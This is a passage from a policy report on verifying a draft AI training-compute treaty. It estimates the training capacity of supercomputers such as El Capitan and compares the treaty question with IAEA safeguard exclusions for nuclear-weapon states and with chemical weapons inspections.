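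The notices give no chip counts for any centre. If China declared 5,000 accelerators at Zhengzhou, analysts could not tell from the notices whether the true number was 5,000 or 50,000. They would need scientific papers, satellite images or records of chip sales.

Absence from the list proves even less. The Commerce Department warned in 1997 that its list was not comprehensive, and the delayed additions of 2026 show that an organisation can be left off for diplomatic reasons even after officials have approved its listing. The United States might also drop a centre as part of a trade deal without learning anything new about its work. An international inspection body would have to treat the list as one government's accusation. China has no seat on the committee and would be unlikely to accept an American listing as grounds for an inspection without more evidence.

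### How export controls changed the chips

NUDT built Tianhe-2 with American processors, and their manufacturer could have told the US government how many it had sold. After the 2015 listing, the university replaced the machine's Intel coprocessors with accelerators of its own design. A count based on NVIDIA, AMD and Intel sales would miss those accelerators, as well as the Chinese chips in LineShine and probably CNIS.

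Export controls only partly explain why China uses its own processors in state supercomputers. TaihuLight, which uses Jiangnan chips, became the world's fastest computer in 2016, three years before the United States listed Jiangnan. China had been developing its own processors for years by then, and would probably have used them in some state machines anyway. But the controls removed much of the choice. In 2022 the United States began to require licences for goods destined for any supercomputer in China, whether or not its owner was on the Entity List (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). The same rule extended the licence requirement to more of the foreign-made goods destined for 28 listed Chinese organisations. The manufacturers added to the list in March 2025 face similar limits on foreign-made goods.

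American chips can also become hard to trace once they reach a reseller. Intel or NVIDIA may know which distributor bought a batch, but the academy's purchases show that the final buyer can be someone else. For a machine built with Chinese chips, inspectors would need production and sales records from Chinese factories.

The listings also give China a reason to withhold those records. In 2025 the United States penalised four manufacturers for helping to build exascale computers. If a declaration named the company that made a new machine's chips or servers, American officials could then add that company to the list. China might therefore declare a machine's size and location but refuse to identify its suppliers, unless the agreement barred other states from using declarations to choose targets for export controls.

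## How large an AI model could these machines train?

El Capitan, the American machine for nuclear weapons simulation, could reach the draft treaty's ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about 16 hours if it ran nothing else. It would need about 66 days for 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which is more than Anthropic used for most of the Claude models it released in 2026. China's OceanLight would take about seven times as long, although both machines are exascale. The largest private data centres would be 17 to 25 times faster than El Capitan.

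### The formula

The calculation multiplies a machine's AI capacity by the time it runs:

training compute = H100-equivalents × 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a machine's peak speed that goes into useful training arithmetic. It is always below 100%, because chips wait for data from memory or other chips, and a run has to restart from a saved copy when hardware fails.

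The estimates below assume that training runs at 40% of a machine's peak speed. El Capitan reached 16.7 exaflop/s on a benchmark that runs mostly in low precision, according to HotHardware's *AMD-Powered El Capitan Supercomputer Rips 17.41 PetaFLOPS To Stay #1 Globally*. That is 38% of its 16-bit peak, though the benchmark solves equations rather than training a model. Scher and colleagues assumed 50% in their treaty draft. The BaGuaLu team, which ran AI training on OceanLight in 2022, reported about 20% of peak. So 40% is reasonable for El Capitan and probably generous for OceanLight. At 20%, all the training times below would double.

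As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), and training on about 20 tokens per parameter makes good use of the compute. By that rule, 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would train a model with about 90 billion parameters on 1.8 trillion tokens, and 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would train one with about 900 billion on 18 trillion. Developers often train a smaller model on more text because smaller models cost less to run.

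### El Capitan

The number of chips in El Capitan is slightly uncertain. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory lists 46,080 in 90 cabinets, while the laboratory's *Reference Systems* gives 44,544, which would fill 87 cabinets. HotHardware also counted 87 cabinets, so Livermore may have added three later. The TOP500 entry implies 45,000 chips. The highest and lowest counts differ by 3%, so 45,000 is close enough to both.

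The sources disagree more about speed. AMD lists a 16-bit peak of 980.6 trillion FLOP/s per chip, about 99% of an H100's, which makes El Capitan equal to about 44,600 H100s, with a combined peak of 44 exaflop/s. Livermore's table lists only 18.2 exaflop/s. AMD's figure is more believable, because Livermore's would mean that the machine reached about 92% of its peak on the low-precision benchmark, although it reached only 64% on the standard 64-bit one. The choice of figure hardly affects the training times, since 40% of AMD's peak is 17.6 exaflop/s, close to the speed El Capitan reached on the low-precision benchmark.

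The calculation is then:

- Speed: 44,600 × 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 0.4 = 1.76 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s
- Time to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP: about 56,700 seconds, or 16 hours
- Time to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP: about 5.67 million seconds, or 66 days

El Capitan would pass the draft's reporting threshold of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in under ten minutes. With the 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation that Scher and colleagues assumed, it would reach the ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in just over six hours.

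### How this compares with Claude

Until recently, outsiders could only estimate how much compute the leading commercial models needed. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong forum post, quotes the statement as saying that many took "considerably less", and says the totals include the later stages of training as well as the first.

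On compute alone, El Capitan could therefore have trained most of those models in about two months or less each. Anthropic's strongest models may be exceptions, since, as Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to the post, "most" doesn't rule out their having used more compute.

A laboratory with the same compute might also produce a much weaker model, because it would lack Anthropic's training methods. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, believes the company trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish says a regulatory threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs could miss capable models, and Anthropic has recommended 10<sup>25</sup> since June. El Capitan would need less than a week for a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs.

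The pseudonymous LessWrong post raises the concern that such efficiency undermines agreements based on monitoring large clusters, since smaller, unmonitored ones could soon be enough to train dangerous models. The concern also applies to government supercomputers. As training methods improve and spread, a machine like El Capitan can train better models without more chips, so leaving it out of an agreement might be safe one year but not a few years later.

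### Why "exascale" is a poor guide

OceanLight's processors each have a 16-bit peak of about 55.3 trillion FLOP/s, so all 107,520 have a combined peak of 5.95 exaflop/s, or about 6,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation, the machine would need 4.9 days for a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and 16 months for one of 10<sup>26</sup>. At the 1 exaflop/s that the BaGuaLu paper reports, it would need 12 days for the smaller run and just over three years for the larger.

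El Capitan's peak is less than twice OceanLight's in 64-bit arithmetic but more than seven times as high in 16-bit arithmetic, because the machines use different chips. El Capitan's AMD chip has circuits built for multiplying blocks of low-precision numbers, and its 16-bit peak is 16 times its ordinary 64-bit peak. The ratio for OceanLight's processor is only four.

LineShine's processors also have a ratio of four. TOP500 ranked LineShine first in 64-bit arithmetic in June 2026 but fourth in mixed precision. Its 16-bit peak equals about 11,000 H100-equivalents. Lux, the new machine at Oak Ridge, has about 10,000, if its 16-bit speed is half its 8-bit speed, as it is on El Capitan's chips. LineShine's 64-bit peak is almost nine times that of Lux, but their capacity for AI is nearly the same. A treaty that applied only to exascale computers would cover OceanLight but not Lux.

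Peak speeds can exaggerate the differences, though. El Capitan's 16-bit peak is about four times LineShine's, but it was only about twice as fast on the low-precision benchmark, where LineShine reached 7.9 exaflop/s, about 72% of its 16-bit peak.

### Planned machines and private data centres

People outside the programme cannot yet do this calculation for Mission and Vision, the next machines at Los Alamos, because NNSA has not announced how many chips they will have. They can do it for Solstice, the machine with 100,000 Blackwell GPUs planned for Argonne.

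NVIDIA's advertised 4-bit speed also assumes a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in the data. Without the shortcut, a Blackwell chip reaches about 2.5 petaflop/s in 16 bits. At that speed, Solstice would have about 250,000 H100-equivalents, five to six times El Capitan's AI capacity. It would have more if Argonne chose the newer Vera Rubin chips.

The table compares the government machines with some of the largest private data centres. Epoch AI estimated the private sites' capacity, and the times assume 40% utilisation at every site.

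| Machine or site | H100-equivalents | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Time to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, SpaceX (projected for July 2026) | 1,100,000 | 38 minutes | 2.7 days |
| Prometheus, Meta (May 2026) | 760,000 | 55 minutes | 3.8 days |
| Solstice, Argonne (planned) | 250,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| Zhangbei, Alibaba (January 2026) | 130,000 | 5.4 hours | 23 days |
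| El Capitan, Livermore | 44,600 | 16 hours | 66 days |
| CNIS, China | 21,000 | 1.4 days | 139 days |
| LineShine, Shenzhen | 11,000 | 2.7 days | 266 days |
| Lux, Oak Ridge | 10,000 | 2.9 days | 293 days |
| OceanLight, China | 6,000 | 4.9 days | 1.3 years |
| Venado, Los Alamos | 2,600 | 11 days | 3.1 years |

These times assume that the whole site is used for one training run, so they are the shortest possible at that utilisation. Private owners rarely do that, since they also need chips to answer customers' questions. The figure for Colossus 2 is a projection, but Epoch AI's *AI data centers* still described the site as the world's largest in November.

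El Capitan has quickly fallen behind the largest AI data centres. When it entered the TOP500 in November 2024, it had nearly half the capacity of Colossus 1, the largest AI data centre at the time. Two years later, it has about 4% of the capacity of Colossus 2. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months. In China, too, companies have overtaken the known state machines. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei has more than three times the combined capacity of CNIS, LineShine and OceanLight.

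Venado is the smallest machine in the table, but the evidence of classified AI work is best for it. Running a finished model takes far less compute than training one, so a machine's size is a poor indicator of whether a laboratory uses it for AI.

### Public and private shares

The public sector's share of AI supercomputing had fallen to about 15% by 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, and companies own nearly all the rest. Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers* shows the same shift in electricity use. The AI supercomputer that used the most power was Oak Ridge's Summit in January 2019, at 13 megawatts, and xAI's Colossus by 2025, at 280 megawatts.

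The weapons laboratories' share is much smaller than 15%. Besides El Capitan, they have three machines built from the same chips. Tuolumne, an unclassified system at Livermore, has 4,608 of these chips, El Dorado at Sandia has 1,536, and rzAdams at Livermore has 512. With Venado and a small Livermore system of 112 H100s, the laboratories' machines total about 54,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI put the world's stock at roughly 15 million in late 2025, so these machines would amount to less than 0.4% of it. The 15% figure is higher because it includes all governments and counts only the supercomputers in Epoch AI's database.

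Leaving out the weapons laboratories would therefore remove very little of the world's compute from a declaration, unless they have large unannounced machines. But a small share of the total can still be enough for a forbidden training run. The laboratories' known capacity is more than 3,000 times the 16 H100s at which Scher and colleagues would require registration.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

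Memory is unlikely to be an obstacle on El Capitan. Training commonly needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or about 14 terabytes for a model with 900 billion parameters, plus space for intermediate results. El Capitan has more than 6,000 terabytes.

The network between the chips matters more, because they must keep exchanging results during training. El Capitan's network provides 200 gigabits per second per chip, about half of what commercial H100 servers usually provide. OceanLight has a worse bottleneck, because the links between its groups of 256 processors can carry only three-sixteenths of the traffic the processors could send. This may be one reason the BaGuaLu team got so little of the machine's peak speed. Slow memory is a less likely reason, since OceanLight's memory is about as fast as El Capitan's relative to its computing speed.

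Adapting AI software to these machines can also take a lot of work. Tom's Hardware reports that AI developers on LineShine had to redesign their programs' basic routines, their scheduling and how they divide data between fast and slow memory to keep the machine's processors busy. El Capitan's AMD chips are more conventional, but much AI software was first written for NVIDIA chips.

The size of model a laboratory could train also depends on people and data. Livermore's engineers know how to keep tens of thousands of chips working on one problem, but most specialists in training large language models work for companies. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would also need roughly 18 trillion tokens of text. The laboratories' records of tests and experiments are valuable, but they can't replace that much text.

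Finally, El Capitan is busy with weapons simulations. If AI training got a tenth of the machine's time, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would take about a week, and a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take nearly two years.

A weapons laboratory may have little reason to attempt either, since it can license a finished model and train it further on its own data. The draft treaty limits such further training to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. El Capitan could reach that limit in about an hour and a half, so the run would be easy to fit between simulations.

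## How do nuclear-weapon states keep sites out of IAEA safeguards?

The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China decide which of their nuclear sites IAEA inspectors may visit. Each government gives the inspectors a list of civil sites that omits its weapons laboratories, and it can remove other sites later. American and Chinese negotiators of a compute agreement would know this kind of exemption and might well propose copying it. But the exemption comes from a treaty that lets these five states have nuclear weapons, whereas a limit on AI training would bind the United States and China themselves.

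### Why only five states have a choice

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses checks called safeguards to verify that states do not turn civil nuclear material into weapons. The most important safeguard is accounting, in which a state reports how much uranium and plutonium a plant holds and inspectors compare the reports with their own measurements. Inspectors also seal containers and install cameras so that nobody can move material unnoticed between visits.

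Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, the five nuclear-weapon states may have nuclear weapons but promise to negotiate about disarmament. All other parties promise not to acquire any, and they must sign IAEA comprehensive safeguards agreements, which cover all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities. The five do not have to sign such agreements, because they can use their own uranium for warheads without breaking the treaty.

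In 1967, while the treaty was under negotiation, Japan and the European Community's members without nuclear weapons objected to this difference. According to the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, a State Department history with the treaty text, they worried mainly about commercial harm. Inspectors might disrupt a German or Japanese nuclear company's work and learn its industrial secrets, while its American competitors would have no inspectors. By the end of the year, the dispute threatened to keep the large industrial countries out of the treaty.

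President Johnson responded on 2 December 1967 by offering to accept safeguards on all US nuclear activities, "excluding only those with direct national security significance", once other countries had safeguards under the treaty. Britain made a similar offer two days later. West Germany and Japan publicly stressed the importance of the offers, and the bureau credits the offers with winning over the key industrial states. France, the Soviet Union and China later signed similar agreements. All five are called voluntary offer agreements, and *Voluntary Offer Agreement*, a page by Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, still explains them as a way to ease fears of commercial disadvantage.

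Even this limited aim looked expensive, because the United States and Britain had as many eligible plants as all the non-nuclear-weapon states together. Inspecting every one would have doubled the agency's safeguards budget. Australia proposed full inspections only at plants that had an advanced design or were sensitive in international competition. The agency's director general later told its board that the agency would use these criteria in the United States.

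### The American agreement of 1980

The United States signed its safeguards agreement with the IAEA (INFCIRC/288) in 1977, and it came into force on 9 December 1980. Under Article 1, the US government gives the agency a list of facilities "not associated with activities with direct national security significance", a phrase the article does not define. The agency can choose sites only from this list, and it inspects them by the same procedures it uses in Japan or Germany. The US government has no say in which listed sites the agency picks, except that the choice must not put one company at a disadvantage against similar ones.

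The United States can also change the list at any time. Under Article 34, as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, the government must give advance notice to remove a site that the agency has selected. The notice must include the site's name, the date, and the quantity and composition of the nuclear material there. The government does not have to give a reason, and in "exceptional circumstances" it can skip the advance notice. For a listed site that the agency has not selected, the notice needs only the name and date.

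The agreement also lets the United States move uranium or plutonium from an inspected plant to a site that is not on the list, including a weapons plant, as long as it notifies the agency first. The agreement does not limit what the government does with the material next. Inspectors are looking for material that disappears without notice.

The agreement lets either side take most disputes to three arbitrators, so in principle the IAEA could challenge a removal. But because Article 1 allows the United States to add and remove facilities "as it deems appropriate", the arbitrators could rule on whether the notice contained the right details, but probably not on whether the site mattered to national security.

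### The Additional Protocol and the law behind it

Safeguards of this kind check the material a state has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, it emerged that Iraq, a party to the NPT, had been running a secret weapons programme. The agency's board responded in 1997 with the Model Additional Protocol, a standard supplement to safeguards agreements. States that adopt it also declare uranium mines, factories that make nuclear equipment, and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors may make short-notice visits, called complementary access, to check that a declaration is correct and complete. By June 2025, according to the IAEA, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had a protocol in force.

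The United States signed its own version of the IAEA's Model Additional Protocol in 1998. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Overview of the IAEA Safeguards Regime* (2008) explains that it matches the model except for two additions. Article 1.b lets the United States exclude anything that would give the IAEA access to activities of direct national security significance, or to locations or information associated with them. This exclusion is wider than the one in the 1980 safeguards agreement, which mentions only facilities. Article 1.c adds a right to managed access.

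Ratification took more than ten years, even with both protections in the text. The Senate gave its consent in March 2004, Congress passed the necessary law in December 2006, and the protocol came into force on 6 January 2009.

That law made the exclusion mandatory rather than optional. Section 8161 of the U.S. Code's *Title 22* prohibits declaring or inspecting under the protocol any "current or former" site of direct national security significance that belongs to the Department of Defense or the Department of Energy, which owns the weapons laboratories. A president could still decide that a particular building at Livermore has no such significance, but could not waive the rule for a building that has it. The section also prohibits giving the IAEA any classified information, explicitly including Restricted Data. The text has not changed since 2006, according to the U.S. Code's *Protection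 of certain information*.

Congress was especially wary of environmental sampling, in which inspectors collect dust, soil or water and look for traces of nuclear work. Before allowing it at any American site, the president must report to Congress that it would help the IAEA detect undeclared activities in a non-nuclear-weapon state and would not expose secrets. Under the law, setting a good example to other countries does not count as help. Yet Congress justified the whole protocol as an example, finding in *22 USC 8101* that American participation was "completely voluntary" and might encourage other states to sign. Congress was evidently more willing to set an example through paperwork and visits to civil sites than through samples that a laboratory abroad could analyse.

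Section 8161 applies only to this protocol and would not govern a compute agreement, but it does suggest what Congress would ask for. The protection of Restricted Data comes from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, so it would also apply to inspectors of computers unless Congress changed the law.

### Who applies the exclusion

Any of six US agencies can invoke the exclusion: the CIA, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the departments of State, Defense, Energy and Commerce. A Department of Defense instruction (DoD 2019) calls the exclusion a "unilateral right" of any of these agencies that has national security interests at stake. The department's procurement rules, under the heading *National security exclusion*, also call the right unilateral but attribute it to the United States as a whole.

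Under the instruction, the Department of Energy and the NRC propose additions and changes to the list. An official called the Nuclear Treaty Manager passes these proposals to the armed services and other parts of the Pentagon, which have 60 days to name facilities that must be removed. The list goes to Congress only after this review, and then to the IAEA. The IAEA therefore does not learn which sites the Pentagon removed.

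Several of the rules favour exclusion:

- If officials lack the information to decide about a facility, they exclude it until they have the information.
- They can exclude a civil facility because it is near a military one, if a visit might give inspectors access to the military site.
- The exclusion covers former military sites as well as current ones, and unclassified information as well as secrets.
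- If circumstances change, they can have a site taken off the list even when it is already under safeguards, either for a set period or indefinitely.

Under the Additional Protocol, the Pentagon declares none of its own activities. For visits to other sites, officials must, under the instruction, use managed access as far as possible and fall back on exclusion if managed access would not protect a secret. American officials accompany the inspectors throughout any visit. If the Pentagon's members of the escort team think the arrangements are failing, they withhold consent and refer the decision to higher officials. If the treaty's deadlines leave no time to settle the matter, the exclusion applies until it is settled.

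These are the Pentagon's procedures. The Department of Energy has the same right over the weapons laboratories but may use it differently. In both cases, the US government reviews exclusions internally. Other departments can object, but the IAEA has no role in the review.

### What the United States declared anyway

The American list of facilities eligible for IAEA safeguards already had more than 200 entries in December 1980, including some Department of Energy facilities. The IAEA first selected two commercial reactors and one fuel factory in 1981, and it changed its selection about every two years until 1988. By the end of 1984 it had selected every commercial plant that made fuel for American power reactors, though some only had to submit information and keep records.

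A few US government sites came under safeguards too. In 1981 the IAEA selected a disused research reactor where the government was storing plutonium. Two years later the United States listed a uranium enrichment plant that the Department of Energy was developing in Portsmouth, Ohio. The plant's centrifuges were meant to raise the share of the uranium isotope that reactors and bombs need. Their design was sensitive, but inspectors still had limited, unannounced access to the halls that housed them. Safeguards at the plant ended in July 1985, after the department cancelled the project and removed the nuclear material.

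The most relevant case for a weapons laboratory is Y-12, a plant in Oak Ridge that makes parts for nuclear weapons. In 1993 President Clinton announced that the United States would put material it no longer needed for defence under safeguards. The IAEA then began to safeguard highly enriched uranium at Y-12 and plutonium at Hanford, where the government had made plutonium for bombs. The United States did not have to give inspectors access to the rest of Y-12. A state can therefore declare one store of material at a weapons site while keeping other work there secret. But surplus uranium is easier to separate from weapons work than a supercomputer that runs warhead simulations and AI models on the same chips.

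Being on the list seldom leads to an inspection. According to the NRC's *International Safeguards*, a web page archived in October 2012, the list included about 265 facilities with NRC or state licences. The IAEA had selected four of them, which sent it accounting data. It was inspecting only one American facility, a Department of Energy storage vault that was not among the four. The NRC places the vault at Savannah River National Laboratory in South Carolina.

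These low numbers are weak evidence of American secrecy, since the IAEA chose them. Its budget is limited, and inspections in the United States leave its inspectors less time for countries where a missing kilogram of plutonium would break the treaty.

National laboratories can also appear in declarations under the Additional Protocol. The United States must report government-funded research on the nuclear fuel cycle, which Department of Energy laboratories often conduct, even if it involves no nuclear material. The law excludes sites of direct national security significance but does not exempt laboratories as a category. A laboratory that does both civil and military work can therefore declare only the civil work, provided that a visit to a civil building would not reveal military work nearby.

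### The other four states

The British agreement restricts its government the most. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2024) covers civil nuclear material, subject to exclusions "for national security reasons only". Britain may remove a site from its list at any time, but only for such reasons and with advance notice. It does not have to prove the reason or explain it in detail. If the secrecy is no longer necessary, Britain must tell the IAEA that the material is available for safeguards again.

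Under the IAEA's *Texte de l'Accord conclu le 27 juillet 1978 entre la France* (1981), safeguards apply to material that France itself designates, and France may remove a site from the list without giving a reason. According to Hiroshima for Peace, a disarmament website, France has reported that inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear community, also check all its facilities with civil nuclear material.

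The Soviet Union offered only "several nuclear power stations and nuclear research reactors" for safeguards. The IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement of 21 February 1985* (1985) leaves the choice of facilities entirely to the Soviet Union, and Russia still uses this agreement. The main clauses of China's agreement are almost identical. According to the IAEA's *Accord du 20 septembre 1988 entre la République populaire de Chine* (1989), China places "some" of its civil facilities under safeguards and may change the list as it sees fit. Under both agreements, either party can end the agreement with six months' notice, after consulting the other, if it thinks the agreement no longer serves its purpose.

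| State and year in force | What it offers | What it may withdraw | Who decides, and on what ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1980 | all facilities without direct national security significance | any site or material, with advance notice except in exceptional circumstances | the United States, as it deems appropriate |
| Britain, 2020 | all civil material, minus security exclusions | any site or material, with advance notice | Britain, for national security reasons only |
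| France, 1981 | material that France designates | any site or material, with notice | France, no ground required |
| Russia, 1985 | some peaceful facilities that it designates | any site or material, with notice | Russia, as it deems appropriate |
| China, 1989 | some civil facilities that it designates | any site or material, with notice | China, as it sees fit |

In all five countries the agency can choose only among the sites that the government has listed.

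The five states' Additional Protocols differ more. Hiroshima for Peace reports that the American protocol allows short-notice visits much like those in non-nuclear-weapon states, and that the United States was the first of the five to host such a visit. The British and French protocols allow these visits with more limits, and the Russian and Chinese protocols don't provide for them.

A broader promise has not meant more inspected sites. China had promised far less than the United States, but it had more sites under safeguards in 2021. According to Hiroshima for Peace's summary of IAEA records, the sites under safeguards that year included three each in Britain, France and China and one each in Russia and the United States. The Chinese sites were a power reactor, a research reactor and an enrichment plant, and the American site was a storage facility. The IAEA does not publish how often it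 inspected any of these sites.

The IAEA's yearly conclusions are equally narrow. For most other states with both kinds of agreement, it tries to establish that no undeclared nuclear material exists anywhere in the country. For the five nuclear-weapon states, its 2024 conclusions covered only nuclear material "in selected facilities". In 2021 it concluded that such material had stayed in peaceful use or that the state had withdrawn it as the agreement allowed. It expressed no view on other sites, which it had not been asked to assess.

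### Why other states could live with this

Inspections in Japan and the United States have different purposes, even if the inspectors do exactly the same things. Japan has promised not to make nuclear weapons, so a hidden store of plutonium there could mean that it was breaking the treaty. The United States has made no such promise, and Livermore openly designs warheads, so finding plutonium there would not be evidence of a violation.

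In the preamble to the American safeguards agreement, the two sides state that its purpose must "differ necessarily" from that of agreements with non-nuclear-weapon states. They describe the aim as showing other countries that safeguards would not put them at a commercial disadvantage. Inspecting American power reactors and fuel factories was enough for that, and inspecting a weapons laboratory such as Livermore would have done little more to reassure a Japanese reactor company. The Senate's report on the Additional Protocol similarly describes the model text as a way to find secret weapons programmes in non-nuclear-weapon states.

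The other parties therefore lost little from the exclusion. It hid weapons work that the treaty already allowed these states to do, and the agency could draw its conclusions without seeing the hidden sites.

The exclusion may also reflect the power of the five nuclear-weapon states. They already had the weapons and were very unlikely to open their weapons laboratories to win a few more signatures. Other states may have accepted the exclusion because they could not get anything better. Both explanations could be true, but they lead to different expectations for AI. If the exclusion depended mainly on power, the United States and China could probably insist on a similar one in an AI agreement. They could also insist on one if the original depended on the treaty's purpose, but the agreement might then not reassure either of them.

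To verify a limit on AI training, inspectors would have to establish that something was absent from a weapons laboratory, which the IAEA has never had to do in the five recognized nuclear-weapon states. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for every party, including the United States and China, the two states on its council. El Capitan, the supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, could complete a run of that size in about 16 hours. China would need some assurance that no banned run had taken place at Livermore, and the United States would need the same assurance about China's weapons academy.

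The comprehensive safeguards agreements, which cover states without the right to nuclear weapons, are a closer precedent for government supercomputers. They let a state take nuclear material out of safeguards for a military use other than weapons, such as fuel for a submarine reactor. Under paragraph 14 of the IAEA's standard text, the state must first agree on arrangements with the agency and must keep it informed of the total quantity and composition of the material outside safeguards. The agency has no right to approve the military work or learn its secrets.

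A treaty that bans a weapon for all parties may exempt no sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, lets a party request an inspection at any location, including military sites.

The voluntary offers would be a closer precedent if the AI agreement had a different purpose. If the United States and China agreed to restrict advanced AI in other countries while keeping the right to develop it themselves, inspections on their own territory would mainly show that companies elsewhere were being treated fairly, as in 1967. Leaving out weapons laboratories would then do little harm. It would also do little harm to a register meant only to give a rough picture of the world's computing power. The exclusion becomes a serious problem once the two states promise to limit their own AI development.

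### Arguments for and against copying the clause

The best argument for an exclusion is that there may be no agreement without one. Congress wrote the nuclear exclusion into law for a protocol that the United States had no obligation to sign, and ratification still took a decade. An AI agreement would require more of the United States, since it would restrict what the government could do. Negotiators who insisted on opening El Capitan to inspection might lose inspections of commercial data centres, which hold far more of the world's AI chips.

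China would probably also want an exclusion. In *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), its report to the NPT's 2026 review conference, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs argues that nuclear transparency should be voluntary and should take each country's security into account. That position concerns nuclear weapons and may not extend to computers. The ministry also opposes a single template for verifying disarmament and wants each treaty to have its own measures, so Chinese diplomats might not accept a clause just because the IAEA has used it.

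American practice suggests that a wide legal right to exclude sites does not always lead to the greatest possible secrecy. The United States could have listed very few sites, but it listed hundreds. It let foreign inspectors make unannounced visits to a hall of secret centrifuges, and it put bomb material at a weapons plant under safeguards. But the United States was glad to show these activities, and it gave up no military advantage because it could withdraw any site or material from safeguards. A government that wanted to train a forbidden model would have much stronger reasons to exclude as much as the law allowed.

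The first argument against the clause is that a state could easily use it to cheat. The state could declare a machine, admit inspectors for a year, then invoke national security to withdraw it and start a prohibited run the next day. Los Alamos moved Venado from open to classified work in 2025 for reasons unrelated to any treaty, but outsiders might not be able to tell such a move from a dishonest one. The nuclear agreements allow withdrawals because nuclear-weapon states may use the material however they like afterwards.

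The Pentagon's definition of an excluded site is also too broad, since it includes any building that the Pentagon owns, leases, funds or uses, now or in the past, for national security. Much of this breadth might do little harm for uranium, which few companies keep in a building that the Pentagon also uses. It is a bigger problem for computing, because a company can rent chips in the same hall to military and commercial customers. Read literally, the definition would cover a commercial data centre in which the Pentagon rented some capacity. The Amazon cloud that NNSA uses for Restricted Data would almost certainly qualify. An exclusion meant for a few laboratories could then remove some of the largest private sites from the agreement, and the rule about missing information would exclude doubtful cases from the start.

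Finally, if one side could leave sites out, the other could too. The United States has usually offered the IAEA more than its agreement required, while China's agreement covers only the facilities that China selects. If a compute agreement let both countries choose which machines to declare, the United States might list all but a handful of its own and receive a short Chinese list in return. It could not complain that China had broken the rules, and American analysts would have to find the missing machines through scientific papers, satellite images and chip sales.

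Some terms in the nuclear agreements would make an exclusion less damaging. Britain's agreement allows removals only for national security reasons and always requires notice. The American agreement requires the government to state how much material is at an inspected site when it removes that site, and paragraph 14 requires a running total of the material outside safeguards. An AI agreement could combine these rules by requiring a state that withdraws a machine to give notice and report the number and type of chips in it. Other parties would then know how much computing power was exempt, but not what it was being used for. It is unclear whether the United States would accept such terms for Livermore, but it has already published the number of chips in El Capitan.

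## Have outsiders ever checked a weapons laboratory or the use of a supercomputer?

In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. In the late 1990s US officials checked exported supercomputers in at least 11 countries. These checks could confirm where a machine was, but US auditors found that they did not establish what it was calculating. Chemical weapons inspectors may go to any site in a member state, including a weapons laboratory, but for at least 25 years no state asked them to do so under that power.

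### Chemical weapons inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans all its members from having chemical weapons. It has no clause like the one that lets nuclear-weapon states keep sites out of IAEA safeguards.

Most inspections are based on declarations. *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a Bureau of Industry and Security bulletin for businesses, says that US companies that make, process or use certain toxic chemicals must file yearly declarations and admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The US declaration must also include any Energy Department laboratory that works with enough of the listed chemicals, but it doesn't have to cover the laboratory's warhead designs or the computers that simulate them.

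Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention may ask the OPCW's director-general to launch a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies calls this right a key element of the convention's verification. The OPCW's council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of the council's members vote against it within 12 hours. Under the AI treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, the council must instead approve each inspection by consensus.

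The convention protects nuclear secrets through managed access. Suppose another member accused the United States of making nerve agent in a building at Livermore. U.S. officials could remove secret papers, cover warhead parts and limit sample analysis to listed chemicals and their breakdown products, so that the samples revealed nothing about nuclear materials. If the building had many secret rooms, they could ask the inspectors to pick a few at random. But they would have to make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever they had covered was unrelated to the accusation.

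The convention lets the host cover computers and log them off. This does little harm to a chemical inspection, because most of the evidence is in tanks, pipes and air filters, but it would keep inspectors of AI training from seeing the main evidence. The host may also keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they enter the country. Traces of nerve agent are hard to clean up in that time, but an operator could stop a training run and delete the files in minutes.

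American law sets further limits. Inspectors need authorisation from the US office in charge of the convention, and agreements about particular sites must list the computers, records and data that they may not examine (U.S. Code, 1998). *22 USC 6724* also bars them from research data unless the convention requires access. A "national security exception" lets the President deny a request to inspect any facility in the country (U.S. Code, 1998). The convention gives a host no right to refuse, so a President who used this power would probably break the treaty.

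No member requested a challenge inspection, at a weapons laboratory or anywhere else, in the convention's first 25 years. The United States has accepted in principle that foreign inspectors could enter Livermore, but the convention's record doesn't show how such a visit would go.

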